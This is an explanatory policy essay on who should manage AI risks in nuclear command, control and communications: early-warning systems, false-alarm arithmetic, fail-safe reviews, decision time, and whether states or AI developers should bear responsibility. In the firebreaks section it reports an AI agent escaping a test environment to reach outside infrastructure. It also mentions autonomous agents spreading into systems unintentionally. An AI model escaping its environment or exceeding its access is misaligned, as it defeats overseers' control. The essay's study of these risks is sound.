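# Who is responsible for managing AI risks around nuclear weapons: governments, international organisations and developers

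## How AI reaches nuclear decisions and who controls each part

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders and send their orders to its weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, including Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Some NC3 systems have used artificial intelligence in modest ways for decades. Newer forms of AI are now entering them, and AI is spreading much faster through the intelligence services, conventional forces and civilian networks on which nuclear decisions also depend. Private companies build most of the advanced models, governments own the weapons, and international organisations write what common rules exist. Who should manage the risk depends largely on who is able to, which differs across these systems.

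### One warning, from sensor to weapon

The American system is the best documented. By some estimates, it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

When a missile is launched from a silo on another continent, US infrared satellites detect its heat, and ground radars track it once it comes into view. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the US Space Force had retired the last two warning satellites of a 1970s programme by October 2026. A newer series now detects launches, and its replacements are on the way. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collects the satellite and radar readings, which are used to judge whether an attack is in progress. That judgement rests on dual phenomenology,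 the military's term for evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared light and radar. The assessment goes to the president and senior commanders, who confer over protected links, if necessary from a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. The order travels by hardened satellites and relay aircraft to bombers, submarines and missile silos.

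Computers have long done much of the sensor work in nuclear early warning. American warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Newer techniques are arriving first at this stage. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other proposals would use software to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or to monitor the sensors for faults.

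The AI now used at the assessment stage is mostly old. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) records the views of thirty specialists who attended a workshop in February 2025. They believed that the United States uses "classic" AI, which follows rules written by programmers, to merge data from several command centres for early warning. A machine-learning model instead finds patterns in data itself, and a generative model, the kind behind chatbots, produces new text or images. The specialists thought the government was probably exploring machine learning but could not tell whether it was considering generative models.

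The Pentagon is seeking a more ambitious system for missile defence. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying from commercial technology firms, invited bids for software to merge video, radar, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software must display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and attach a confidence score to each alert. The alerts must serve analysts who approve each step, people who only supervise, and automated workflows with no one approving or supervising. The contract is not for nuclear command, but some of the radars that warn of nuclear attack also serve missile defence, so the separation between the two is partly administrative.

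The leader's part of the chain is more contentious. Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command in charge of American nuclear forces, has spoken of AI tools for wargaming and decision support, meaning software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who then decides. His remarks, reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, concern what AI can do rather than what STRATCOM has installed. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, worries about where such tools lead. His speech to Nobel laureates, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), described a president with little time choosing from a list of countermoves that an algorithm had composed.

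The only step the US government has ruled out giving to AI is the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its stated policy keeps a human in the loop, so no system can act on nuclear use until a person approves. A 2024 statute adds that AI should not compromise the validation of orders or the human actions needed to execute them. People sometimes shorten this to "no AI in NC3". Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the policy, calls that version "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 podcast. McGuire thinks AI has to be throughout the warning and detection systems, but that the president must keep the decision to use the weapons.

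Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) points out that AI can affect both, in very different ways. A promise about authority does not cover the equipment, even though a president who acts on a warning depends on the people or systems that produced it.

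### Always and never

Under what specialists call the always/never requirement, nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never work otherwise. The US Defense Department, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is meant to ensure authorised use and to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

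Either "always" or "never" would be easy to achieve alone, but most steps towards one make the other harder. A weapon that nobody can fire satisfies "never" perfectly, and one wired straight to a radar goes a long way towards "always". A lower alarm threshold catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms. An extra check against false alarms uses up some of the short time available before a missile arrives.

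A hypothetical example shows how reliable a warning system must be. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests, odd reflections of sunlight and debris falling from orbit, and misreads one in 10,000 as an attack. It would give a false warning of nuclear attack about once every ten years, even though most software firms would consider that error rate very good. If the true chance of an attack is one in 1,000 per year, about 99 in every 100 warnings will be false, even if the system never misses a real attack. If a second type of sensor has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both will misread the same event about once in 100 million events, or once in 100,000 years.

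This is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology, and it holds only if the two sensors are independent. If one AI model merges both feeds and misreads one event in 10,000 whatever the sensors report, the false warning every ten years returns. This can happen without anyone deliberately removing a safeguard, because both sensors are still there but no longer provide independent checks. Software that combines sources, which is much of what AI offers a warning system, therefore needs scrutiny beyond a simple accuracy figure.

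In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. Erin Dumbacher recalled the episode in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarises in Bulgarian. Merging streams of warning data is low-stakes only while someone who receives the result is free to disbelieve it. The episode is therefore a reason to resist one classification from the Federation of American Scientists workshop, where participants put early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI so long as older software merely merges the data. The participants themselves noted that people readily follow a machine's instructions even when they have visible reasons not to, a tendency known as automation bias.

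There is also a good argument for using AI in nuclear systems. Technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, as Agahi notes, and software that recognises a failing sensor would directly serve the "never" half. Humans make mistakes too. But while most software developers can release a product, see it fail and repair it, engineers working on nuclear systems can hardly find out by experience whether they have improved them. Nobody has a sample of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test a model, adversaries have good reason to feed it deceptive signals, and the equipment must keep working during and after an attack that would destroy much of it. The workshop's participants thought AI most useful where real data, clear measures of success and human oversight are all available. In a nuclear crisis, real data and clear measures of success are scarce, and there may be too little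 time for human oversight.

### Developer, contractor, operator

A developer trains a model, a contractor builds it into a military system, and an operator, usually a military command, uses the system and decides what to do with its output. Discussions of "the AI companies" in this field tend not to distinguish between these roles.

In July 2026 Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian on air and missile defence, and the arms manufacturer BAE has a similar arrangement with Scale AI, according to Military Times. In such partnerships, the developer determines what the model learned. The contractor determines much of what matters afterwards, such as which data reach the model, how uncertainty is displayed, and what happens automatically when a score passes a threshold. The operator writes the requirement and can reject the product. These labels describe roles, and one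 firm sometimes fills two of them, as when Northrop wrote its own software for false missile tracks.

Secrecy also limits what each party knows about the system. Vendors for the Pentagon's missile-threat software must be able to hold a facility clearance and must assign staff with top-secret clearances throughout the agreement, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). They first demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to a cleared contractor, but has no cleared staff on the project, may never learn how the model behaves on classified data.

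A state that operates nuclear weapons can also depend on foreign suppliers for AI, which can leave it with full legal authority over a weapon but much less control over software that informs its use. Britain relies on American technology for much of its military AI, and War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports anxiety in Westminster about a foreign "kill switch". The worry concerns military AI in general, and no public evidence links such a switch to the British nuclear deterrent.

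### Three routes to a nuclear risk

AI can affect nuclear risk from inside the nuclear forces, from the military and intelligence systems around them, or from outside the military, and different people control the AI in each case.

The state controls nearly every part of AI use in its nuclear forces. No developer can put a model into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without the state's permission. In the United States, the defence secretary made STRATCOM the single operational commander for NC3 after a 2018 review, and Congress controls the funding, which the Congressional Budget Office estimates at $154 billion for the decade from 2025. Contractors shape the details within the state's specification. A developer can refuse to sell, disclose a model's known weaknesses or help with testing, but it cannot see whether anyone follows its advice. International bodies have the least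 control. None has a right to inspect any state's NC3. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on human control, but it cannot require them to.

Shanahan worries more about the systems around the nuclear forces. On this view, the most consequential risks may come from AI that has no authority over nuclear weapons but changes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly acts on their behalf. For example, if a state uses AI to find and track a rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines, the rival can lose confidence that its forces would survive a first strike. It then has a reason to launch early in a crisis and to build more weapons in peacetime. This can happen even if neither state has put AI into its own NC3.

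American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for action against missiles before they fly, by sabotage, cyberattack or air strike, and some of the equipment for it is on sale. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* links this doctrine to Rhombus, a firm with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform that supports strategic decisions. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That error rate of roughly 22 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about or how difficult they were, but it is too high to rely on for pre-empting a nuclear attack. Rhombus officials say their system helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is the company's account of its own product, but such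 an outcome is possible, since better information can stop a war as well as start one.

Missile defence has a similar effect. The US Space Force's Space Systems Command has signed twenty agreements with twelve companies for space-based interceptors, and says such defences must be integrated with AI. American planners may see these interceptors as protection, but Russian or Chinese planners may worry that too few of their missiles would get through after an American first strike.

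Another danger is entanglement, the sharing of sensors and networks between nuclear and conventional forces. Kimball gives the example of a cyberattack on a conventional command network that the victim mistakes for an attack on its nuclear arsenal because the two systems are connected. Reports about a conventional strike also suggest that human oversight may not catch AI targeting errors. On 28 February 2026, an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it reportedly failed to catch the error.

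Control is more scattered outside the nuclear forces than inside them. The state is still the strongest party, but the relevant officials work in intelligence agencies, conventional commands and procurement offices, and may not think of their work as nuclear. Contractors have more freedom because they can bring in commercial products quickly. This gives developers some leverage, since governments buy their general-purpose models and must at least negotiate the terms. Much of the outcome also depends on the rival state, whose fears no purchaser can manage alone. International bodies can help by fostering common understandings about which systems to leave untouched, but they cannot compel anyone to keep to them.

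Developers have more control over risks that arise outside the military. Dumbacher's essay describes how convincing fake video or audio could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an adversary was about to strike first. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop also raised the possibility that AI will help hackers, including some without state backing, and that autonomous agents might spread into systems where nobody meant them to be. The contractor has no part in most of these cases, and the military operator learns of them late. The developer can test a model before release, limit what it will do and monitor how customers use it. It can do little of this once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model run), because anyone can then copy and alter the model. Governments can regulate developers, and international bodies can try to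 keep the rules from differing too much between countries. A government also has a last chance to stop an error it did not cause, by requiring independent confirmation of any video before it is used in a decision on nuclear use.

### How far use has gone

Two statements from 2026 seem to conflict. In March, Correll told a congressional committee that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and tied this to a departmental drive for an "AI-first" workforce. In June, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the integration of AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They acknowledged that some work continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but said the department was focusing mainly on planning, intelligence analysis, operations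 and office functions.

Both can be true. Correll went on to talk about analysing and interpreting large streams of data, and a headquarters can depend on AI for that without a single learned model in the path from warning to launch. Correll was also addressing legislators who oversee the command, two months after the Pentagon had announced a strategy to speed up the adoption of AI across all military functions (Machi, 2026, *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy*), and a commander in that position had little reason to sound hesitant. Scharre and Depp's judgement fits better with the other public evidence, including the remark by workshop participants that much of American NC3 is too old to support AI immediately. Most likely, AI is used heavily in the analytical work around nuclear forces, while the warning system runs on old rule-based software, with some newer software in development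 at the edges.

This picture will soon be out of date. The same participants thought the age of the equipment gave time to decide where AI should and should not be used, but that time runs out as the new satellites, aircraft and networks arrive. They also knew of no agreed American guidance or measures for assessing a proposal to add AI to NC3, or for comparing it with a cheaper alternative. One attraction of AI is that it might give leaders more time to decide, but a change of doctrine might also do that, and a fast analysis might tempt them to decide sooner.

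Much less is known about the other nuclear-armed states. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) examined the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five had older forms of AI somewhere in their systems and saw value in AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions. They approached integration differently because their doctrines and civil-military relations differed. Official sources gave few details, and public information on the four states besides the United States was so scarce that the project commissioned separate surveys of what writers in each country had published. The study did not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. The best-known case of automation is an older Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which was built so that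 a retaliatory order could still go out after an attack had destroyed the leadership.

Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret. This secrecy creates risk because a government that does not know how a rival's system works may assume the worst, for instance that the rival has connected its launch systems to its early-warning systems, and may set its own forces to act faster in response. Most of the states concerned have made some promise of human control, but these promises do not allow outsiders to inspect the systems.

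Responsibility for preventing an AI model from contributing to a false warning that reaches a president could be assigned by control, knowledge, profit or legal authority. If it follows control, it falls on the state for anything inside its nuclear forces, and increasingly on developers for systems closer to civilian models. If it follows knowledge, it is divided, since the developer knows the model, the contractor knows the system and the operator knows the mission, while secrecy keeps them from combining what they know. If it follows profit, it falls on companies, some of which sell military AI on untested claims of effectiveness, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, whose complaint is about military AI generally. If it follows legal authority, it falls on governments, which alone can order nuclear use and alone can bind companies or one another. For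 most products these four criteria agree closely enough that nobody has to choose between them, but around nuclear weapons they conflict, and much of the disagreement over who should manage the risk is about which of them should count.

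## The case for states first and developers in support

In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin assigns responsibility according to who has control. For AI in general, Gryazin argues that governments and international organisations must make and enforce the rules, while developers must be transparent, give access for testing, and build systems that people can monitor and halt. In nuclear operations, states bear primary responsibility because they control the arsenals, the command systems and the doctrine for using the weapons. Gryazin was responding to the Rome Declaration, in which Nobel laureates and others called for a treaty on AI in nuclear command. Gryazin thinks states can take practical steps while diplomats negotiate.

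This split is plausible because the dangers of nuclear weapons and AI differ. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes those of nuclear weapons as certain and fairly well understood, and those of AI as uncertain, changing and present across military and civilian life. A government knows how many warheads it has and who guards them, but it cannot know as much about every copy of a general-purpose AI model, so it needs help from the companies that make these models.

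### The argument from control

Gryazin gives the reason for putting states first in a single sentence. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The duty to prevent a harm falls first on whoever is best able to prevent it.
2. Whether an AI error leads to nuclear use depends mostly on the arsenal, doctrine and command system around the AI.
3. Only the state controls its arsenal, doctrine and command system.
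4. So the state bears primary responsibility for keeping AI errors from leading to nuclear use.

This case depends largely on the claim that the people and procedures around an AI model matter more than the model itself. An accident in November 1979 supports this claim. Someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a Texas National Security Review article, that an AI system merging all the warning sensors would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data. No developer could have trained this error away, since the model would have read its inputs correctly. Catching it required someone who could check information other than the sensor data, and only the state can ensure that such a person is present and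 has time to object.

The premise that duty follows ability is easier to challenge. A company that knows of a defect in its model and keeps quiet has done wrong, even if the buyer could have found the defect. Gryazin's word "primary" is consistent with this. American practice also divides responsibility partly by control. The US Department of Defense has custody of a nuclear weapon for most of its life and, according to its handbook on nuclear matters, is therefore responsible for a wide range of operational requirements. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for designing and producing the warheads and for the technology that keeps them safe and secure. But the NNSA is a government agency with access to the secrets it needs, and most AI companies are in a much weaker position to answer for how their product performs inside a weapon system.

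States also have a practical reason to start with what each can do alone. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may have better prospects on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear questions. Even so, a government would probably have to wait a long time for its rivals to act.

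### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe measure is a safeguard that prevents the failure of one part from causing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces the term to a 1958 US Air Force plan under which forces on alert could launch but would not continue to their targets without a further order. Later examples include coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one can launch or detonate a weapon alone. A fail-safe review is an independent, repeated check of whether such safeguards still work.

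Only the United States is known to have done comprehensive reviews, and it has done two. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a committee for the first, which ran from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the unclassified parts of the committee's report. The committee examined whether the command system could meet both halves of the always/never requirement. Three working groups and five study groups supported it. To protect their independence, they heard from experts outside government, had people argue against their findings, and took account of dissent.

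The reviewers considered coded control devices for nuclear weapons at sea, and devices that could destroy a weapon after launch. The Navy finished adding the coded devices to its ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997, so a review can lead to hardware changes within about five years. Little is publicly known about what happened to the proposals for destroying a weapon in flight, and most of the review's findings remain classified.

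Congress required the second review in 2022. It covered the weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess an attack, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. The reviewers finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. By October 2025 the Trump administration had made no public statement about the findings, Berghofer reports. The two reviews finished 32 years apart, and at that pace the next would finish in 2056. Reviews that far apart are too infrequent to count as periodic in a field where the technology changes every few months.

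A manual from the US Department of Defense (1996) also provides for safety studies, certification, and analyses of how an unauthorised or inadvertent launch might happen. In a fail-safe review, people who do not run the system examine it as a whole. France's defence code sets out comparable safeguards, the *contrôle gouvernemental*, which separate the people responsible for security from those who would carry out an order. The government reports on these safeguards to parliament. Britain appears to have a group that audits the vulnerability of its deterrent, but says almost nothing about it in public.

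In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), senior director Isabelle Williams explains why AI calls for a new kind of review. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before relying on it. AI may undermine all three assumptions. An inspector can certify a coded lock because it does the same thing every time until it breaks, but a learned model can respond unexpectedly to an input that nobody tested, and an update can invalidate earlier test results.

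Williams also wants governments to look beyond NC3 to the AI used in related intelligence, cyber and targeting work. Gryazin would have reviewers ask whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibilities are still clear, and whether people can interrupt or override an automated process. Reviewers would repeat these questions as the technology changes.

A state can carry out a fail-safe review without a negotiation, a treaty or verification, as APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific* points out. This is the main attraction of such reviews, which the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Fail-Safe Review* project calls the best single prospect for reducing nuclear risk today. It is also their main weakness, because a secret review gives a rival no reassurance, and nobody outside the government can tell whether it was thorough or whether anyone acted on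 it. Berghofer proposes that states publish the outline of their safeguards without the details, as France does. NTI and its partners have held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but no review in any of those countries has become public.

### Firebreaks and decision time

Between reviews, a state can use firebreaks, which are technical or procedural barriers that keep an AI system from data or functions outside its assigned role. Software that predicts when a missile part will fail, for example, needs readings from the missile but no connection to the network that carries launch orders. Gryazin cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident shows that a state should not rely on assurances about how a model will behave, though it does not show that a language model could break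 into nuclear command.

Firebreaks give less protection against false beliefs. If an analyst accepts a model's wrong conclusion and passes it on, the error gets past the firebreak in the analyst's report. People then need time to find the mistake, and in a nuclear crisis they may have very little. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, which means firing its missiles before the incoming ones land. This could leave a president less than 20 minutes to decide, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

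De-alerting lengthens the time a state needs to launch, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles. It reduces AI risk even if nobody understands the AI. If a warning of a long-range missile attack is false, this becomes clear in about half an hour, when no missiles land. A state whose missiles take hours to prepare cannot fire them before then, whether the false warning came from an AI model, a faulty radar or a training tape.

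The argument against de-alerting is that it weakens the "always" half of the always/never requirement. An enemy might destroy the missiles before their crews could prepare them, and a rush to restore readiness in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Submarines at sea reduce the concern about survival because they can wait until an attack is certain. Lin makes the related point that a state without land-based missiles in silos would have no need to launch them on warning, but takes no position on whether the United States should give them up.

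Gryazin recommends other ways to lengthen decision time, including hotlines and advance notice of exercises. But governments are mostly doing the opposite. Perry World House describes nuclear-armed states responding to growing risk by investing in deterrence, with a large American missile-defence programme and a French plan for a bigger arsenal. Control over alert levels lets a government lengthen decision time but doesn't make it want to, so assigning responsibility to states because they have this control offers no remedy when a state can act but declines.

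### Assessing AI before it goes in

Fail-safe reviews examine a whole system at long intervals. A state also needs a way to judge each proposed use of AI. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American method for this, but a federation memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, proposes one.

STRATCOM, the NNSA, the military research agency DARPA, the Pentagon's policy office and its office for nuclear deterrence would write the framework. STRATCOM would then apply it with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which already tests military AI. Assessors would measure how often a model confidently presents false content, using data similar to what it would handle in service, some of it secret. They would test whether operators defer to the model too readily when tired,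 distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the system, for instance by planting false data in its training material.

The test with tired operators is the best idea in the memo. Automation bias depends on both people and software, so a developer cannot measure it by testing the model alone. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for the American arsenal and has no members chosen for their knowledge of AI. But the proposal is less independent than the 1990s review, because every body it names belongs to the government and several are responsible for modernising the forces that would be judged under the framework.

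War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. A ceiling would let a government reject a system that keeps a human in the loop but is still too dangerous. It would have to be the same for every state. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* observes that each state decides how much risk to accept when it adopts AI. Without a common ceiling, the nine nuclear-armed governments could each accept a different level of risk, and a mistaken launch would kill people in countries that had no say in those decisions.

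Showing that a system meets the ceiling is difficult. No accidental nuclear strike has happened in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk were the same every year, it could be as high as 3.6 per cent a year and still be compatible with that record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing from experience alone that the risk was below one in a million per year would take about three million years without an accidental strike.

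Engineers therefore have to estimate how often each component fails and combine the results. This works tolerably well for switches and locks, which they can test thousands of times, but badly for a model that interprets a nuclear crisis, because tests on peacetime data are a poor guide to how it would perform in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies this as a central obstacle to ensuring that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. A numerical ceiling might still be useful if governments treated a system whose risk nobody could estimate as having exceeded it.

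### Limits a state sets for itself

Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, offers five principles for governments deciding where AI belongs in their nuclear forces:

1. People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
2. A government should judge the risks and benefits of AI together with the rest of its nuclear posture, including its forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
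3. Rivals are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI, because they could not verify them.
4. A state can reduce the risks that come from its own use of AI.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

Lin prefers self-imposed limits because verification is difficult. Satellites can see a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but AI work happens indoors and most of it is civilian. An inspector would have to read the code actually running on a computer, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. A limit that a state sets on its own systems needs no inspection because the state has its own reasons to avoid starting a war by mistake.

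In Lin's view, six conditions make a use of AI less risky: the stakes are low; businesses are pursuing something similar; people have time to review the output; there is a clear right answer to check it against; the rest of the system can carry on without the AI; and something independent can limit the damage if the AI fails. Predicting when parts will wear out largely meets these conditions, while recommending a course of action during an attack fails nearly all of them.

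Lin says that the conditions can't be measured on a common scale, but also that a use of AI makes more sense the more of them it meets. Counting conditions could mislead, because a system that met five but failed the one on stakes might be the most dangerous system a state had.

Personnel screening is a modest but convincing example of how AI can strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates everyone who works with its nuclear weapons for signs such as debt, drug use or security violations. AI could flag cases for a person to examine, without any connection to warning or launch systems.

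A state's self-restraint does not limit a rival's AI, such as software for tracking submarines. Lin accepts this, and concludes only that states should not rely on mutual agreements to deal with it. A state can still adjust its own posture, for instance by making its forces harder to find, but this only reduces the effects of AI that the rival still controls.

A self-imposed limit can also be too vague to have any effect. The 2024 American statute on AI and nuclear safeguards, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives no test for deciding whether a system compromises those safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' framework would help supply one.

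### Responsibility without inspection

Williams observes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. If so, this is a problem for Gryazin's division of duties, which gives primary responsibility to officials who may not know what to ask, supported by engineers who may not know what matters in nuclear operations. A developer that promised transparency might, for example, hand over scores on coding and language tests when the operator needed to know what the model does when two radars give conflicting readings.

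The obvious remedy is to have both kinds of expert work together with the same security clearance. Both American fail-safe reviews gave outsiders access to classified information, and NTI recommended substantial input from scientists and private companies for the second. But many of the leading experts on the most advanced models work for the companies that hope to sell them, so a government will struggle to find AI reviewers who are both expert and independent.

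Even good reviewers may be unable to tell how a system works. If the developer keeps the details secret, a government can make disclosure a condition of the contract. But sometimes nobody knows how the system works. Lin explains that a machine-learning model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and a person who examines them generally cannot work out the rules they represent. It may seem unfair to hold a state responsible for a machine that its makers cannot fully explain.

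Governments already answer for nuclear systems they do not fully understand. In January 2019 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said he was confident that the American nuclear command, control and communications system worked, but that he did not understand why or how. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes his later testimony to Congress that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces. His lack of understanding did not make anyone else responsible for the system. But his confidence came from the system's long record of service, which a new AI model would lack.

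The better reply is that the state chooses whether to rely on the model. Nothing enters nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without the state's permission, so it can leave out any model that it can neither inspect nor test well enough to compensate. A government that installs such a model anyway has accepted the risk and cannot later use the model's opacity as an excuse. The drawback is that a strict version of this rule would keep most machine learning out of nuclear warning, including software that might detect a failing sensor.

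The reply is weaker outside NC3, where AI can influence a nuclear decision without any official approving it for that purpose. An analyst might use a commercial model to summarise satellite images, and the summary might pass through several offices and reach a president with no mention of the model. Gryazin's minimum conditions for human control include telling decision-makers when AI has generated an assessment. A state can impose that rule on its own agencies and is responsible if it does not.

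Where nobody can read a model's reasoning, testing has to replace inspection, and thorough testing often requires the developer's help. The state may bear primary responsibility, but it cannot fulfil that responsibility alone unless it builds its own models or uses none.

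## The case for binding rules on states and companies

Gryazin's division of duties works only if states use their control and developers fulfil their duty to help. Oliver Meier, who works at the same think tank, doubts that companies will help. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association doubts that either companies or governments will do enough voluntarily. Meier and Kimball both want enforceable rules.

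### An encyclical and a reply

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter that ranks among the highest forms of Catholic teaching) about AI. He observes that private companies, often transnational, now drive the technology with more resources than many governments have. He holds people morally responsible for systems they design or finance that exploit human weakness. But as Cusimano Love (2026) explains in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Leo rejects the idea that technical power gives anyone a right to govern, as part of his call for AI to be "disarmed". He sets three requirements for military AI: people must be able to trace accountability to a human decision, force must stay under effective human control, and countries must build a shared framework to curb the arms race.

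Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch in the Vatican. Meier's response, the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), calls the speech a missed "Oppenheimer moment". After the Second World War, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, warned policymakers about their invention and used their standing in Washington to promote controls. Some suffered greatly for it. Meier thinks Olah had a similar platform and used it to pass the problem to others. Olah blamed incentives, asked outsiders to insist that companies do the right thing, and left the hardest social questions to the Church. He did not mention war, although the encyclical discusses both autonomous weapons and the growing risk of nuclear war. Meier argues that if a company that presents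 itself as more responsible than its competitors will not accept responsibility, governments and international organisations will have to impose it.

Olah's own text, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), supports a kinder reading, that he is admitting a problem more than evading it. Olah says that every leading AI laboratory, including Anthropic, is under pressure to make money, stay at the front of research and serve geopolitical ends. He adds that pride and ambition contribute, and that even sincere people feel these pressures. He concludes that AI will go well only if people outside the laboratories, including governments, watch them closely and tell them when they are failing. In an opinion piece, Wagman (2026) cites this alongside a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies are themselves the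 next tier of risk, and takes both men to agree with the Pope that companies cannot govern AI alone.

Meier's pairing of the two texts is also a little unfair. He sets Olah's admission that nobody has a mechanism for sharing AI's gains against the Pope's complaint that companies extract health and genetic data from poor regions, but Olah was talking about a different problem, lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Meier is more convincing about children. Olah said that a laboratory cannot answer what it means for families to flourish. That may be true, but a laboratory can still decide whether its own product exploits a child's weaknesses.

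The main gap in the speech is that Olah asks for critics but never for laws. A company can listen to a critic and change nothing. If the incentives are as strong as Olah says, they will often outweigh criticism, especially when a competitor is ready to take the contract. A law that binds every company removes this penalty for restraint, which no company can do alone. Olah's premises therefore largely support Meier's conclusion, and do so better than Meier's own evidence. The speech lasted only seven minutes, a limit Meier acknowledges, so its silence about nuclear war is weak evidence of how a company would behave if a government wanted its model for nuclear command. Meier also acknowledges that Anthropic had refused a Pentagon demand to drop its principles on human control in warfare.

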